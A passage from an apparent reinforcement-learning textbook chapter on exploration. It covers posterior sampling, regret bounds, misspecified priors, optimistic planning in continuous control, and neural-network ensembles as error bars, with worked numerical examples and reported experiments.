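An optimistic agent plans for the most favourable model consistent with its data. Posterior sampling instead draws one model at random from the agent's current beliefs and plans for that. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for clinical trials, and in bandit problems it is known as Thompson sampling. Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000 as a heuristic. Osband and colleagues named the method posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) and proved one of the first regret bounds for an algorithm that doesn't rely on optimism. Their bound is on regret averaged over environments, so it is a weaker guarantee than the UCRL2 theorem.

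### One episode of PSRL

The agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over MDPs that expresses its initial beliefs. Before each episode, it updates the prior with all the data so far to get the posterior. It then draws one MDP from the posterior, computes the best policy for that MDP, and follows this policy for all H steps.

A common prior for transition probabilities is the Dirichlet, which works like a set of counts. Suppose an action can lead to two states, and the agent starts with a count of 1 for each. After 7 transitions to the first state and 3 to the second, the counts are 8 and 4. The agent's draws of the probability of reaching the first state then average 0.67, with a standard deviation of 0.13. After 700 and 300 transitions, the standard deviation is only 0.014. The agent explores because its draws for a rarely tried action vary widely, and some make the action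 look good enough to try.

The agent has to sample a whole model, not just the next outcome. Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024), in *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, compare a fair coin with a coin that always lands on the same, unknown side. The next toss is equally likely to be heads with either coin, but only with the second coin does it reveal how later tosses will land. An agent that samples only the next outcome can't tell the two coins apart, and they show that such agents can have linear regret.

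### The lemma that replaces optimism

Suppose nature draws the true environment M* from the agent's prior. If the posterior after some history gives one model a probability of 70%, that model is the true one in 70% of the cases with this history. The agent also draws it 70% of the time. Given the history, the true model and the sampled model M_k therefore have the same distribution, so for any function g that the history determines,

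$$\mathbb{E}[g(M^*)\mid\text{history}]=\mathbb{E}[g(M_k)\mid\text{history}]$$

The analysis of optimism split the gap into V* − Ṽ, which is at most zero when the confidence set is valid, and Ṽ − V^π, which shrinks as data accumulate. Under PSRL, the agent's policy π is the best policy in the sampled model, Ṽ is its value in that model, and V* − Ṽ can be positive or negative. But V* is the value of the best policy in the true model, so by the posterior-sampling lemma V* and Ṽ are equal on average, and their difference disappears from the expected regret.

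What remains is how much the sampled model overrates the policy in use, and new data reduce this as they do for UCRL2. The proof puts a confidence set around the observed frequencies. The true model lies in this set with high probability, and by the lemma the sampled model does so with the same probability, so the two can't be far apart. Adding up the error bars over all visits gives an expected regret of order

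$$HS\sqrt{AT\ln(SAT)}$$

for any prior. This resembles the UCRL2 bound, with H in place of the diameter D.

PSRL never computes the confidence set, which appears only in the proof. A loose confidence set therefore weakens PSRL's guarantee but doesn't slow its learning, whereas it does slow UCRL2's. Osband and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a six-state RiverSwim and on random environments with ten states and five actions, averaging 20 runs of 10,000 steps.

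| Environment | Regret of PSRL | Regret of UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, reset every 20 steps | 69 | 1,260 |
| RiverSwim, no resets | 106 | 3,640 |
| Random, reset every 20 steps | 10,400 | 59,200 |
| Random, no resets | 7,300 | 113,000 |

The random environments favour PSRL, because the experimenters drew them from its prior. RiverSwim doesn't give PSRL this advantage, yet its lead there is just as clear. The theorem doesn't cover the version of PSRL used without resets, which replanned whenever a count doubled.

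### Bayesian and worst-case regret

The expectation in this theorem is over both the environment, drawn from the prior, and the randomness in the agent's interaction with it. Regret averaged this way is called Bayesian regret. The UCRL2 theorem instead bounds worst-case regret, so its guarantee applies to every environment in a class.

The difference can be very large. Suppose a delivery robot knows a route that gives a reward of 0.5 per episode. A shortcut gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, so one try reveals which. The robot's prior probability that the shortcut is good is w. Until the robot first tries the shortcut, PSRL samples the good model, and so takes the shortcut, with probability w in each episode. If the shortcut is good, the robot waits 1/w − 1 episodes on average before trying it and loses 0.5 in each. If the shortcut is bad, the robot loses 0.5 once.

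| Prior weight of the good shortcut | Regret if it is bad | Regret if it is good | Average over the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 0.99 |
| One in a million | 0.5 | 500,000 | just under 1 |
| 0 | 0 | grows forever | 0 |

The Bayesian regret is always below 1, because the environments with enormous regret have tiny weights. An optimistic agent whose confidence set contained both models would take the shortcut at once and lose at most 0.5 in either case.

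If the Bayesian regret is at most B, an environment with prior weight w can have a regret of at most B/w, since a higher regret would push the average above B by itself. The limit is 100B for a weight of 1%, and there is no limit for a weight of zero.

A Dirichlet prior covers a continuum of environments and gives each one probability zero, so dividing by the prior probability works only for groups of environments. Osband and colleagues prove that if a group has positive prior probability and the true environment comes from it, regret divided by T^α tends to zero in probability for any α above 1/2. This result still averages over the group, so it may not hold for every environment in it.

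A worst-case bound, by contrast, implies a Bayesian bound of the same size for every prior on the class. For a company that sends robots to thousands of buildings and knows how buildings vary, Bayesian regret is a sensible measure of total losses. But the owner of one unusual building could still face large losses even when Bayesian regret is low.

### When the prior is wrong

The lemma also assumes that the agent's prior matches the distribution that environments really come from. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, measure what a mismatch costs Thompson sampling. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. With average rewards between 0 and 1, an agent with the wrong prior loses at most

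$$2T^2\varepsilon$$

in expected reward over T rounds, compared with an agent that has the right one.

To see why, suppose the two agents run side by side. As long as they have seen the same data, their posteriors differ on average by at most 2ε in each round, so they choose different actions with probability at most 2ε. The probability that they choose different actions at some point in T rounds is at most 2Tε, and their total rewards then differ by at most T, so the expected loss is at most 2T²ε. With ε = 0.01, this bound is 2 over 10 rounds, and from 50 rounds on it is no better than the trivial bound T.

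The T² factor is unavoidable in general. When ε is small and there are many more options than rounds, Simchowitz and colleagues construct two priors for which the loss is about T²ε/2. Drawing k models in each round and following the most favourable one makes the agent more optimistic, but it also makes both bounds k times larger, so the agent can become more sensitive to its prior.

An agent that faces many similar tasks can estimate the prior from the early ones. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a standard family of priors, estimating it to within an error of ε takes on the order of A²/ε² tasks. With A = 6 options and ε = 0.01, that is 360,000 tasks, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Meta-Learning for Simple Regret Minimization* (2022) extends the analysis to an agent judged only on the option it finally recommends, where a wrong prior adds regret of order Tε.

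These bounds are most useful for short runs. In a long run, the data can overcome a poor prior as long as the prior gives the truth some weight, but this can take a long time, as the shortcut example shows. A prior that is too vague does less damage than one that is too confident. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) proves that, when rewards are linear in d unknown parameters, a wider prior adds a one-off amount of regret from exploration. After that, regret grows like d√T however wide the prior was.

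With an overconfident prior, Thompson sampling's loss per round may never vanish. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025) notes that the algorithm can explore the best action too little if the prior makes that action seem unlikely to be best. Earlier work found combinations of prior and environment in which the loss persists. The standard worst-case bounds for Thompson sampling in bandits avoid this by assuming a diffuse prior. The paper's own method replaces the prior with a trained sequence model, and its bound includes a per-round penalty for the model's errors, which doesn't shrink over time. In a simpler setting, Cai and colleagues show that such a penalty is unavoidable in general.

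*Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) tested its algorithm with four families of priors and found sublinear regret with all of them. Such experiments can make the problem of a bad prior look milder, because changing a prior's shape is a less severe test than giving the true model almost no weight.

If the agent's prior excludes the true model, more data may not help. For problems with two options, *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) classifies the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling. In some cases the agent's beliefs settle on the better option. In others they settle on one of the two options by chance, or they never settle and the agent keeps switching.

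### Why sampling can beat optimism

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, attribute UCRL2's poor results to the way its error bars combine. UCRL2 gives each state and action its own error bar, and its planner can set every estimate to the most favourable end of its error bar at the same time.

Suppose a robot enters one of 100 rooms at random in each episode and receives a reward of 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 in every room. After 10,000 episodes, it has visited each room about 100 times. The 99% error bar from the bandit example has a half-width of 0.16 for each room. An optimistic planner raises all 100 estimates by 0.16, so it values the episode at 0.66. But all 10,000 observations together give an error bar for the overall average with a half-width of only 0.016. The separate bars overstate the uncertainty in that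 average by a factor of 10, the square root of the number of rooms.

A sampled model's estimates are too high for some rooms and too low for others, and most of these errors cancel. Errors also cancel across the steps of an episode. If each of the H steps has a separate confidence interval, optimistic errors add up in proportion to H, while independent random errors add up only in proportion to √H. A joint confidence set for all the estimates would rule out the extreme combinations, but it can make planning much harder.

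Osband and Van Roy use this cancellation to prove an expected regret bound of order H√(SAT) for PSRL, a factor of √S smaller than the previous bound. The proof requires independent Dirichlet priors on the transition probabilities. They conjecture that the true rate is √(HSAT).

This was tested on chains of up to 100 states, with ten runs of up to ten million episodes each. A chain of N states has N steps per episode, and only a policy of always moving right earns anything on average. An agent that explores carelessly needs on the order of 2^N episodes to find that policy. A third algorithm, Gaussian PSRL, adds random noise to the estimated values instead of sampling a model. The learning time is the number of episodes until the average gap is at most 0.1.

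| Algorithm | Regret rate | Predicted learning time | Effect of doubling the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | HS√(AT) | N⁵ | 32 times longer |
| Gaussian PSRL | H√(SAT) | N⁴ | 16 times longer |
| PSRL | √(HSAT), conjectured | N³ | 8 times longer |

The measured times matched these predictions almost exactly, and both sampling algorithms found the best policy in every run. The chains were deliberately hard and didn't come from PSRL's prior, so the result suggests that PSRL also does well where its Bayesian guarantee doesn't apply. But the experiment covered only one family of environments.

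Osband and Van Roy also argue that an optimistic algorithm as statistically efficient as PSRL would probably be computationally intractable. UCBVI weakens this argument for finite MDPs, since it achieves the best worst-case rate using error bars on values and ordinary planning. The comparison with UCRL2 is therefore stronger evidence against separate error bars on the model than against optimism itself.

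### The best rate for any prior

Another theorem by Osband and Van Roy converts regret bounds for optimistic algorithms into bounds for PSRL. If the standard proof gives an optimistic algorithm a worst-case regret bound f, with the error probability δ set to 1/T, then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most 2f + 2. This holds even if the optimistic algorithm is too slow to run.

UCBVI's guarantee doesn't transfer in this way. As Goo and Hong (2026) explain in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, its optimistic values need not belong to any single MDP in a confidence set. They prove directly that unmodified PSRL has a Bayesian regret of order

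$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2$$

up to logarithms. The first term is the best possible rate when transition probabilities may change from step to step within an episode. With six states, two actions and ten steps, it overtakes the second term after about 4,300 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The prior can be anything, including one in which data about one action change the agent's beliefs about all the others. Earlier proofs of comparable rates needed independent priors because of a difficulty with the sampled model. Its transition probabilities P_k and its values V_k come from the same draw, so an error in one can line up with an error in the other. Goo and Hong insert the observed frequencies p̂ between the sampled and the true model:

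$$(P_k-P^*)V_k=(P_k-\hat p)V_k+(\hat p-P^*)V^*+(\hat p-P^*)(V_k-V^*)$$

Each of the first two terms pairs a model with its own values. For any fixed model those values are also fixed, so a narrow error bar is enough, and the lemma extends it to the sampled model. Only the last term needs an error bar that holds for all possible values, which is wider by a factor of √S. But that term is a product of two errors that both shrink with data, so the extra factor does not appear in the leading term of the bound.

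If the transition probabilities are the same at every step, the best possible rate is lower by a factor of √H. The theorem doesn't achieve that rate, so it doesn't settle Osband and Van Roy's conjecture. The theorem also assumes that the environment is drawn from the agent's prior.

### Worst-case guarantees for sampling

The lemma does not apply to a single fixed environment. There, the sampled value Ṽ may be below V* in most episodes, and the difference V* − Ṽ then remains in the regret. To address this, researchers have widened the posterior and drawn several models, so that at least one is likely to be optimistic.

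Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, did this for environments without resets. For each state and action with enough data, their algorithm samples on the order of S sets of transition probabilities from a widened posterior and lets the planner choose among them. They announced a worst-case regret of order D√(SAT) when T is at least S⁵A, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S.

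The proof relied on a lemma about how far observed frequencies stray from the true probabilities. Under the lemma, the total error over all next states stays below √(2 ln(1/δ)/n) after n tries, with probability 1 − δ, however many next states there are. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) shows why this fails. If 100 next states are equally likely and the agent has tried the action 10,000 times, the total error should exceed 0.024 only 5% of the time. But the average error is about 0.08, and it grows with the square root of the number of next states.

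Agrawal and Jia acknowledged the mistake. The journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (Agrawal and Jia, 2022), proves a regret bound of order DS√(AT), the same as UCRL2's. The algorithm still has a practical advantage over UCRL2 because it can plan with any standard method for solving MDPs.

*Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2022) proves that its algorithm, OPSRL, achieves the optimal worst-case regret rate of √(H³SAK) for fixed-length episodes, up to logarithmic factors. OPSRL starts from a prior in which every action leads to an imaginary state with a higher reward than any real one, and it also widens the posterior. Each draw then has at least about an 8% chance of being optimistic about a given action, so with a moderate number of draws, at least one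 is very likely to be optimistic. With six states, two actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 210 draws per state, action and step.

OPSRL performed about as well as PSRL and better than UCBVI in a grid world with 100 states, averaged over four runs. Its extra optimism gave it a worst-case guarantee but no clear gain in performance over PSRL in this experiment. Tiapkin and colleagues left open whether PSRL has such a guarantee with a single draw from the ordinary posterior. Boone, Kone and colleagues reported in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (October 2026) that PSRL still had no worst-case regret bound.

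Boone and colleagues instead study regret in one fixed environment as the number of episodes grows. The best policy in a sampled model may gather information poorly, so their algorithm uses the sample only to decide when to explore. If the sampled model's best policy is also optimal under the observed frequencies, the agent follows the best policy under those frequencies. Otherwise, it runs a fixed exploration policy π₀, which must have some chance of trying every action in every state. The algorithm also forces a little exploration, mainly to simplify the proof.

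Suppose each exploration episode provides an amount of information I against the confusing model that is hardest to rule out. After m such episodes, the agent draws a model like that with a probability of roughly e^(−mI), which falls to 1/K when m is (ln K)/I. If π₀ loses Δ₀ per episode, the regret is therefore at most about

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{I}\ln K$$

With Δ₀ = 2 and I = 0.05, that is about 550 over a million episodes. The result uses uniform priors and one draw per episode, and it doesn't average over environments. But it holds only in the limit of many episodes and if the best policy is unique. The constant also depends on π₀, and the best exploration policy depends on the environment the agent is still learning.

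## How do the guarantees extend to robots and other continuous systems?

The algorithms so far learn mostly by counting visits. A robot arm almost never returns to exactly the same joint angles and speeds, so its model has to use data from one state to predict what will happen in nearby ones. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020), in *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, extend optimism to such systems. Their algorithm, H-UCRL, can run with neural networks, and they prove that its regret is sublinear for a better-understood type of model.

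In a continuous system, the state is a list of real numbers, and the next state is f(s,a) plus random noise, where the agent doesn't know the function f. For every state and action, the model gives a mean prediction μ(s,a) and an error bar βσ(s,a) for each state dimension. σ measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, and a larger multiplier β makes the error bar wider and more conservative.

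### Optimism as an extra control

A direct copy of UCRL2 would search through every function that fits inside the error bars, which is generally intractable. H-UCRL instead gives the planner an imagined control z, with one number between −1 and 1 for each state dimension:

$$\tilde s'=\mu(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,z+\text{noise}$$

Suppose the model predicts that a push will move a cart to 2.0 metres, with σ = 0.1 and β = 2. The planner can then use the imagined control, without penalty, to place the cart anywhere from 1.8 to 2.2 metres, and it picks the position that leads to the highest predicted reward. UCRL2's planner similarly moves probability to the best next state. The robot carries out only the real action, and as data narrow the error bars, the imagined control can shift the predicted position less.

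The result is an ordinary control problem with one extra control for each state dimension. Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, has 17 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, so the planner works with 23 controls. Engineers can use the same planning software as for a known model, although it may not find the best plan.

### What the theorem assumes

The dynamics must be Lipschitz, meaning the next state changes by at most L_f times the change in the current state and action. A walking robot violates this condition when a tiny change in its foot's position determines whether the foot catches the edge of a step or just misses it.

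The policies, rewards, mean predictions and error bars must be Lipschitz too. Curi and colleagues consider this a mild condition, since most rewards in control problems vary smoothly and designers choose the policies. But a reward that is 1 if a parcel is delivered and 0 otherwise does not vary smoothly.

The noise must be independent from step to step and sub-Gaussian, which means that large shocks are about as rare as under a normal distribution. The agent is also assumed to know the reward function, although Curi and colleagues say that standard techniques extend the result to unknown rewards. Every episode must start from the same known state.

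The most demanding assumption is calibration. With probability at least 1 − δ, the model must satisfy

$$|f(s,a)-\mu_k(s,a)|\le\beta_k\,\sigma_k(s,a)$$

in every state dimension, for all states, actions and episodes k at once. A model whose bars contain the truth in 99% of states doesn't meet this condition. If the bars fail along the best route, the agent may dismiss that route for good, as it does when a confidence set is too narrow. On the other hand, the bars only need to cover predictions one step ahead, because the planner chains them together itself.

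### Calibrated error bars from Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process models the function's values at any set of inputs as jointly normal. A formula called a kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. The common squared exponential kernel gives a correlation of exp(−x²/2ℓ²) at distance x, where ℓ is the length scale. If σ starts at 1 everywhere, one measurement with a noise variance of 0.1 lowers it to 0.30 at the measured input, 0.82 one length scale away and 0.99 two length scales away.

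The kernel also defines a class of functions, built by adding up kernel-shaped bumps, and a norm that measures their complexity. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, while a function with many steep wiggles has a much larger one. Curi and colleagues use an earlier theorem, which guarantees calibration if the norm of f is at most B and

$$\beta=B+4\nu\sqrt{I+1+\ln(1/\delta)}$$

where ν is the noise level and I is the amount of information the data give about f. With B = 2, ν = 0.1, I = 20 and δ = 0.05, β is about 4. The theorem covers every function within the norm limit, even one chosen by an adversary, so the resulting regret bound is worst-case rather than Bayesian. But the designer has to know both B and a suitable kernel. If the length scale is far too long, the true dynamics may have an enormous norm or none at all, and the guarantee no longer applies.

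No comparable theorem exists for neural networks. Training fits a network to the available data but does not guarantee that its error bars contain the true values elsewhere. Curi and colleagues acknowledge that networks are not calibrated in general and suggest recalibrating them.

### The regret bound

For K episodes of H steps, Curi and colleagues prove a regret bound of order

$$(L_\sigma\beta)^H\sqrt{K\,H^3\,I_K},\qquad I_K=\max\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big\|\sigma_{k-1}(s_{k,h},a_{k,h})\big\|^2$$

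L_σ limits how quickly the error bars widen as the state changes. The maximum in I_K is taken over everything the agent might visit, so I_K is the total squared uncertainty the agent would encounter if it always went where the model was least certain. If the model never learned anything, I_K would grow in proportion to K and the bound would be linear in K.

For a Gaussian process, I_K can't grow much faster than the maximum information gain, which is the most information that a given number of measurements can provide. With a noise variance of 0.1, a thousand measurements at one input provide 4.6 units of information in total, while a thousand measurements of unrelated quantities provide about 1,200. Under a smooth kernel, measurements at nearby inputs are almost repeats, so the maximum information gain grows slowly. The bound on I_K is larger than this gain by a factor of H, because the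 model updates only between episodes and the agent could spend a whole episode in one uncertain state.

The proof splits the gap as before. Some setting of the imagined control reproduces the true dynamics exactly, so the optimistic value is at least the true optimum. It remains to compare the imagined run with the real one, under the same policy and the same noise. If the two are a distance e_h apart after h steps, then

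$$e_{h+1}\le 2\beta\,\|\sigma(s_h)\|+\big(L+2\beta L_\sigma\sqrt{1+L_\pi}\big)\,e_h$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics when the agent follows its policy, and L_π is that of the policy itself. The first term is the new error at this step. The second is the old error, which can grow for two reasons. The dynamics may drive the two runs apart, and the error bar may be wider at the imagined state than at the real state, where the agent collects its data.

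Repeating this for H steps produces the exponential factor. If L_σβ = 2, the factor is about 1,000 for H = 10 and 10¹⁵ for H = 50. These figures are too low because the order notation leaves out part of the factor. The proof uses 1 + L + 2βL_σ√(1 + L_π), raised to the power H − 1. With L_σβ still equal to 2 and L_f and L_π both equal to 1, this is about 145 million for H = 10.

The multiplier β also grows as data accumulate. For the squared exponential kernel, with p state dimensions and q action dimensions, Curi and colleagues' bound contains the factor

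$$\big(p^2(p+q)\ln(pHK)\big)^{(H+1)/2}$$

For a fixed H, the regret is sublinear because any fixed power of a logarithm eventually grows more slowly than √K. But with ten steps per episode, two state dimensions, one action dimension and a loss of at most 1 per episode, the logarithmic factor alone keeps the bound above the trivial bound of K until about 5 × 10³² episodes.

With rougher kernels, the regret bound can fail to be even sublinear. For the Matérn family, which allows less smooth functions, the best bound Curi and colleagues had on the information gain grew roughly like K^c, with c between 0 and 1. Since β grows like the square root of the information gain, the regret bound is sublinear only if c(H + 1) is below 1. For ten-step episodes, c would have to be below 0.09.

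### Avoiding the exponential factor

An earlier algorithm, GP-UCRL, has a bound without this explicit factor. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, assume that the agent knows a constant L_V that limits how much the value of the next state can change when its mean shifts. A prediction error of x then costs at most L_V·x, and the proof doesn't have to follow the error through the rest of the episode. When the information gains γ are large compared with the episode length, the regret is of order

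$$(\gamma_{\text{reward}}+L_V\,\gamma_{\text{dynamics}})\sqrt{T}$$

up to logarithms. They also prove a Bayesian bound of the same form for posterior sampling.

To use L_V, GP-UCRL has to search only through models that respect this limit, and Chowdhury and Gopalan acknowledge that such optimistic planning is generally intractable. L_V can also grow exponentially with H. If a small difference in position doubles at every step, it can matter about 2^H times as much by the end of the episode. When Curi and colleagues add a similar restriction to their proof, the powers of β and L_σ disappear but L_f^H remains. For H = 50, this factor is about 117 if L_f is 1.1 and about 10¹⁵ if L_f is 2.

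The two papers also give different information gains for the squared exponential kernel. Chowdhury and Gopalan give order (ln t)^d after t measurements in d dimensions. Curi and colleagues use a figure that grows only as ln t, the growth rate Chowdhury and Gopalan give for linear kernels. With the larger figure, H-UCRL's bound is still sublinear in K but takes even longer to become useful.

If the agent can assume only that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz, every algorithm's worst-case regret is exponential in the horizon H. *No-Regret Reinforcement Learning in Smooth MDPs* (Maran, Metelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower bound of order 2^H·K^((d+1)/(d+2)), where d is the total number of state and action dimensions. This doesn't show that H-UCRL's factor is necessary for Gaussian processes, because their kernels impose more structure than Lipschitz continuity.

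Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, replace the exponential factor with a polynomial one by assuming Gaussian noise. If the model's prediction is wrong by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the predicted and true distributions of the next state overlap by 96%. We can therefore pair the imagined and real runs so that they land on exactly the same state 96% of the time. When they do, later steps have no gap to magnify. In the proof, each step contributes its squared prediction error divided by the noise variance, capped at 1.

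Their algorithm, LC³, assumes that the mean next state is a linear function of m known features of the state and action. It estimates the coefficients by least squares and plans with the most favourable coefficients in a confidence set around the estimate. If each step costs at most 1 and m + p is at least H, the regret is of order

$$\sqrt{m\,(m+p)\,H^3K}$$

up to logarithms. With 20 features, two state dimensions and ten steps, this falls below the trivial bound after about 4,400 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The features may be discontinuous, so the dynamics can include sudden jumps. The noise level enters only through a logarithm, although a system with no noise at all falls outside the theorem. Kakade and colleagues assume that some solver can find the optimistic plan, which is NP-hard in general.

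Another approach is to assume that transitions always bring nearby states closer together, so that errors shrink. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (Long, Li and Wu, 2026) uses this assumption to avoid an exponential constant in its bound for an agent that predicts transitions by averaging past ones, with more weight on those from nearby states. For two state dimensions and one action dimension, the bound is of order H^(6/5)·K^(5/6). The assumption is strong, since it rules out even an action that leaves a robot in place.

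Their bound also gets worse quickly as dimensions are added. To halve its average loss, the agent needs four times as many episodes if regret is of order √K, and 64 times as many if it is of order K^(5/6). For a robot arm with 14 state dimensions and 7 action dimensions, the exponent is 35/36 and the agent needs about 69 billion times as many.

Smoother functions are easier to learn in many dimensions. Maran and colleagues cite a 2023 result for Matérn kernels in which regret grows like K^((m+d)/(2m+d)), where m now measures smoothness. In three dimensions, the exponent falls from 0.75 at m = 1.5 to 0.57 at m = 10. *Local Linearity* (Maran, Papini and colleagues, 2024) shows that regret can be both sublinear in K and polynomial in H if the states and actions can be divided into regions where a linear function of known features closely approximates the values that planning produces. The paper's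 algorithm, CINDERELLA, fits a separate function in each region.

### When optimism helps in practice

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy planning, which maximizes the reward averaged over the model's uncertainty, and with approximate posterior sampling. They used an ensemble of five neural networks as the model for all three methods, varied the penalty for large actions, and ran each method with five random seeds.

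| Task | Steps per episode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up, penalty 0 | 400 | All three methods do equally well |
| Pendulum swing-up, penalty 0.1 | 400 | H-UCRL succeeds; greedy planning succeeds only in some runs |
| Pendulum swing-up, penalty 0.2 | 400 | Only H-UCRL succeeds |
| Reacher and Pusher | 150 | All three do equally well at every penalty |
| Reacher with a sparse reward | 150 | H-UCRL does best, especially at high penalties |
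| Half-Cheetah | 1,000 | H-UCRL learns fastest at every penalty |

The pendulum starts at the bottom and earns a reward only near the top. Without a penalty on pushes, random movements are enough to discover the swing-up. With the penalty, a small push looks worse than doing nothing, and the greedy planner may never move because it averages the few favourable predictions with many unfavourable ones. H-UCRL plans with the favourable predictions, so it attempts the swing-up.

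Greedy planning did as well as optimism in Reacher, where a seven-jointed arm moves its hand to a target, and in Pusher, where it pushes an object to one. The reward in both tasks improves steadily as the distance shrinks, so the agent can learn from even a poor plan which direction is better. Curi and colleagues suggested that this reward, together with having plenty of motors for the task, explains the result. To test this, they changed Reacher's reward so that it was high only near the target, and H-UCRL, the optimistic method, then outperformed greedy planning.

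In Kakade and colleagues' maze experiment, neither a greedy planner with a neural-network ensemble nor random movement reached the goal in 50 episodes. Their own agent used a form of posterior sampling rather than LC³ itself. At its best setting, it first reached the goal after an average of 25 episodes over four runs. In another experiment, a simulated arm and hand had to pick up an unfamiliar object. The agent succeeded within ten attempts when its features came from six physics simulators, but made no progress with generic random features. The simulator features supplied much of the knowledge that the theorem assumes.

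Posterior sampling did poorly in Curi and colleagues' experiments, although one form of it, PSRL, had clearly beaten UCRL2 on small MDPs. They tested several explanations, including that it had too few networks, but even with 20, 50 or 100 it found the swing-up in only one run out of five at a penalty of 0.1, and in none at 0.2. Their preferred explanation is that a single sampled network must be favourable along the whole route, while H-UCRL can use the most favourable prediction at each step. If five networks are enough to cover the possibilities for one step, covering every combination over ten steps could take 5¹⁰ networks, or about 10 million. PSRL's earlier success also relied on exact samples from the posterior, which are not available for large networks.

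These results support optimism as a method, but the theorem doesn't explain them. The networks have no calibration guarantee, and the planner finds only approximate solutions. For Half-Cheetah's 1,000-step episodes, the exponential factor would be about 10³⁰¹ if L_σβ were 2.

### Where greedy planning is enough

Theory supports greedy planning in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic in the state and action. Engineers use it to keep a system close to a target without excessive effort. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) shows that if an agent fits a model and plans as if it were true, its extra cost grows with the square of the model's error. The comparable bound for an earlier method that allowed for model uncertainty grows in direct proportion to the error.

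A one-step example shows why. A cart is 1 metre from its target, and each unit of effort u moves it 2 metres. The cost is the squared final distance plus the squared effort, (1 + 2u)² + u². The best choice is u = −0.4, which gives a cost of 0.2. If the agent's estimate is 2.1 metres per unit of effort, it chooses u = −0.388, and the cost is 0.35% above the minimum. If the estimate is 2.2 metres, the cost is 1.4% above the minimum. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the extra cost, because the cost curve is flat at its lowest point.

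The agent still needs some variety in its actions to learn the dynamics, but random noise is enough. Suppose exploration costs an average of x per step. After T steps, the squared error of the model is of order 1/(xT). In a bandit problem, the loss from choosing the wrong option can be proportional to the error itself, so the total is of order

$$xT+T\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{xT}}$$

which is lowest when x is about T^(−1/3) and gives the T^(2/3) regret of random exploration. In linear-quadratic control, the loss is proportional to the squared error, and the total is of order

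$$xT+T\cdot\frac{1}{xT}$$

which is lowest when x is about T^(−1/2) and gives a regret of order √T.

Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove that this simple method achieves regret of order √(q²pT), and that no algorithm, optimistic or not, can improve the rate's dependence on T and the dimensions p and q. They ask whether other large classes of problems are this easy, or whether linear-quadratic control is an exception.

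## Can disagreement among neural networks replace a confidence set?

Neural networks can model systems that are too complex for a Gaussian process, but no theorem bounds their prediction error. A common substitute for such a bound is a deep ensemble, which consists of several networks trained separately on the same task. An agent can use the spread of their predictions as an error bar, because at least some of the networks must be wrong when they disagree. However, the networks may all make the same error, in which case the spread is small even though the predictions are wrong.

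### How an ensemble measures uncertainty

The networks usually have the same design but start from different random weights and process the data in a different order. Some designers also give each network a different sample of the data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the prediction of M networks as their average and the disagreement as their variance:

$$\mu(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}f_m(s,a),\qquad \sigma^2(s,a)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|f_m(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\|^2$$

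If five networks predict that a push will move a cart to 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres, the average is 2.0 and the spread σ is 0.14. More data about such pushes should bring the predictions closer together.

An optimistic agent can put an error bar of βσ around the average, as H-UCRL does, or add a multiple of σ to the reward as an exploration bonus. It can also pick one network at random and plan with it for a whole episode, which is a rough form of posterior sampling.

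### When all the networks are wrong

Suppose a delivery robot has only driven up gentle ramps, and it slowed down more on the steeper ones. It can take a known route worth 0.5 per episode or a shortcut up a much steeper ramp. Five networks extend the trend and predict that the robot will usually stall on the shortcut. They estimate the shortcut's average reward at 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.31. In fact, the motor shifts to a lower gear on steep ramps, and the shortcut is worth 0.8.

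The spread among the networks is 0.006, while the error is 0.5, about 79 times as large. With β = 2, the top of the error bar is 0.31, so the robot never tries the shortcut and loses 0.3 per episode. It would try the shortcut only if β were above about 32.

More networks would not help. Let each network's error be b + e, where b is the bias they share and e is an independent error with variance v. The expected squared error of the average is then

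$$b^2+\frac{v}{M}$$

The spread estimates v but contains no information about b. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which tests ensembles on engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow error bars even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

If the model overrated a shortcut, the robot would try it and correct the model, so only pessimistic errors last, as they do when a confidence set is too narrow.

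### How accurate the error bars are

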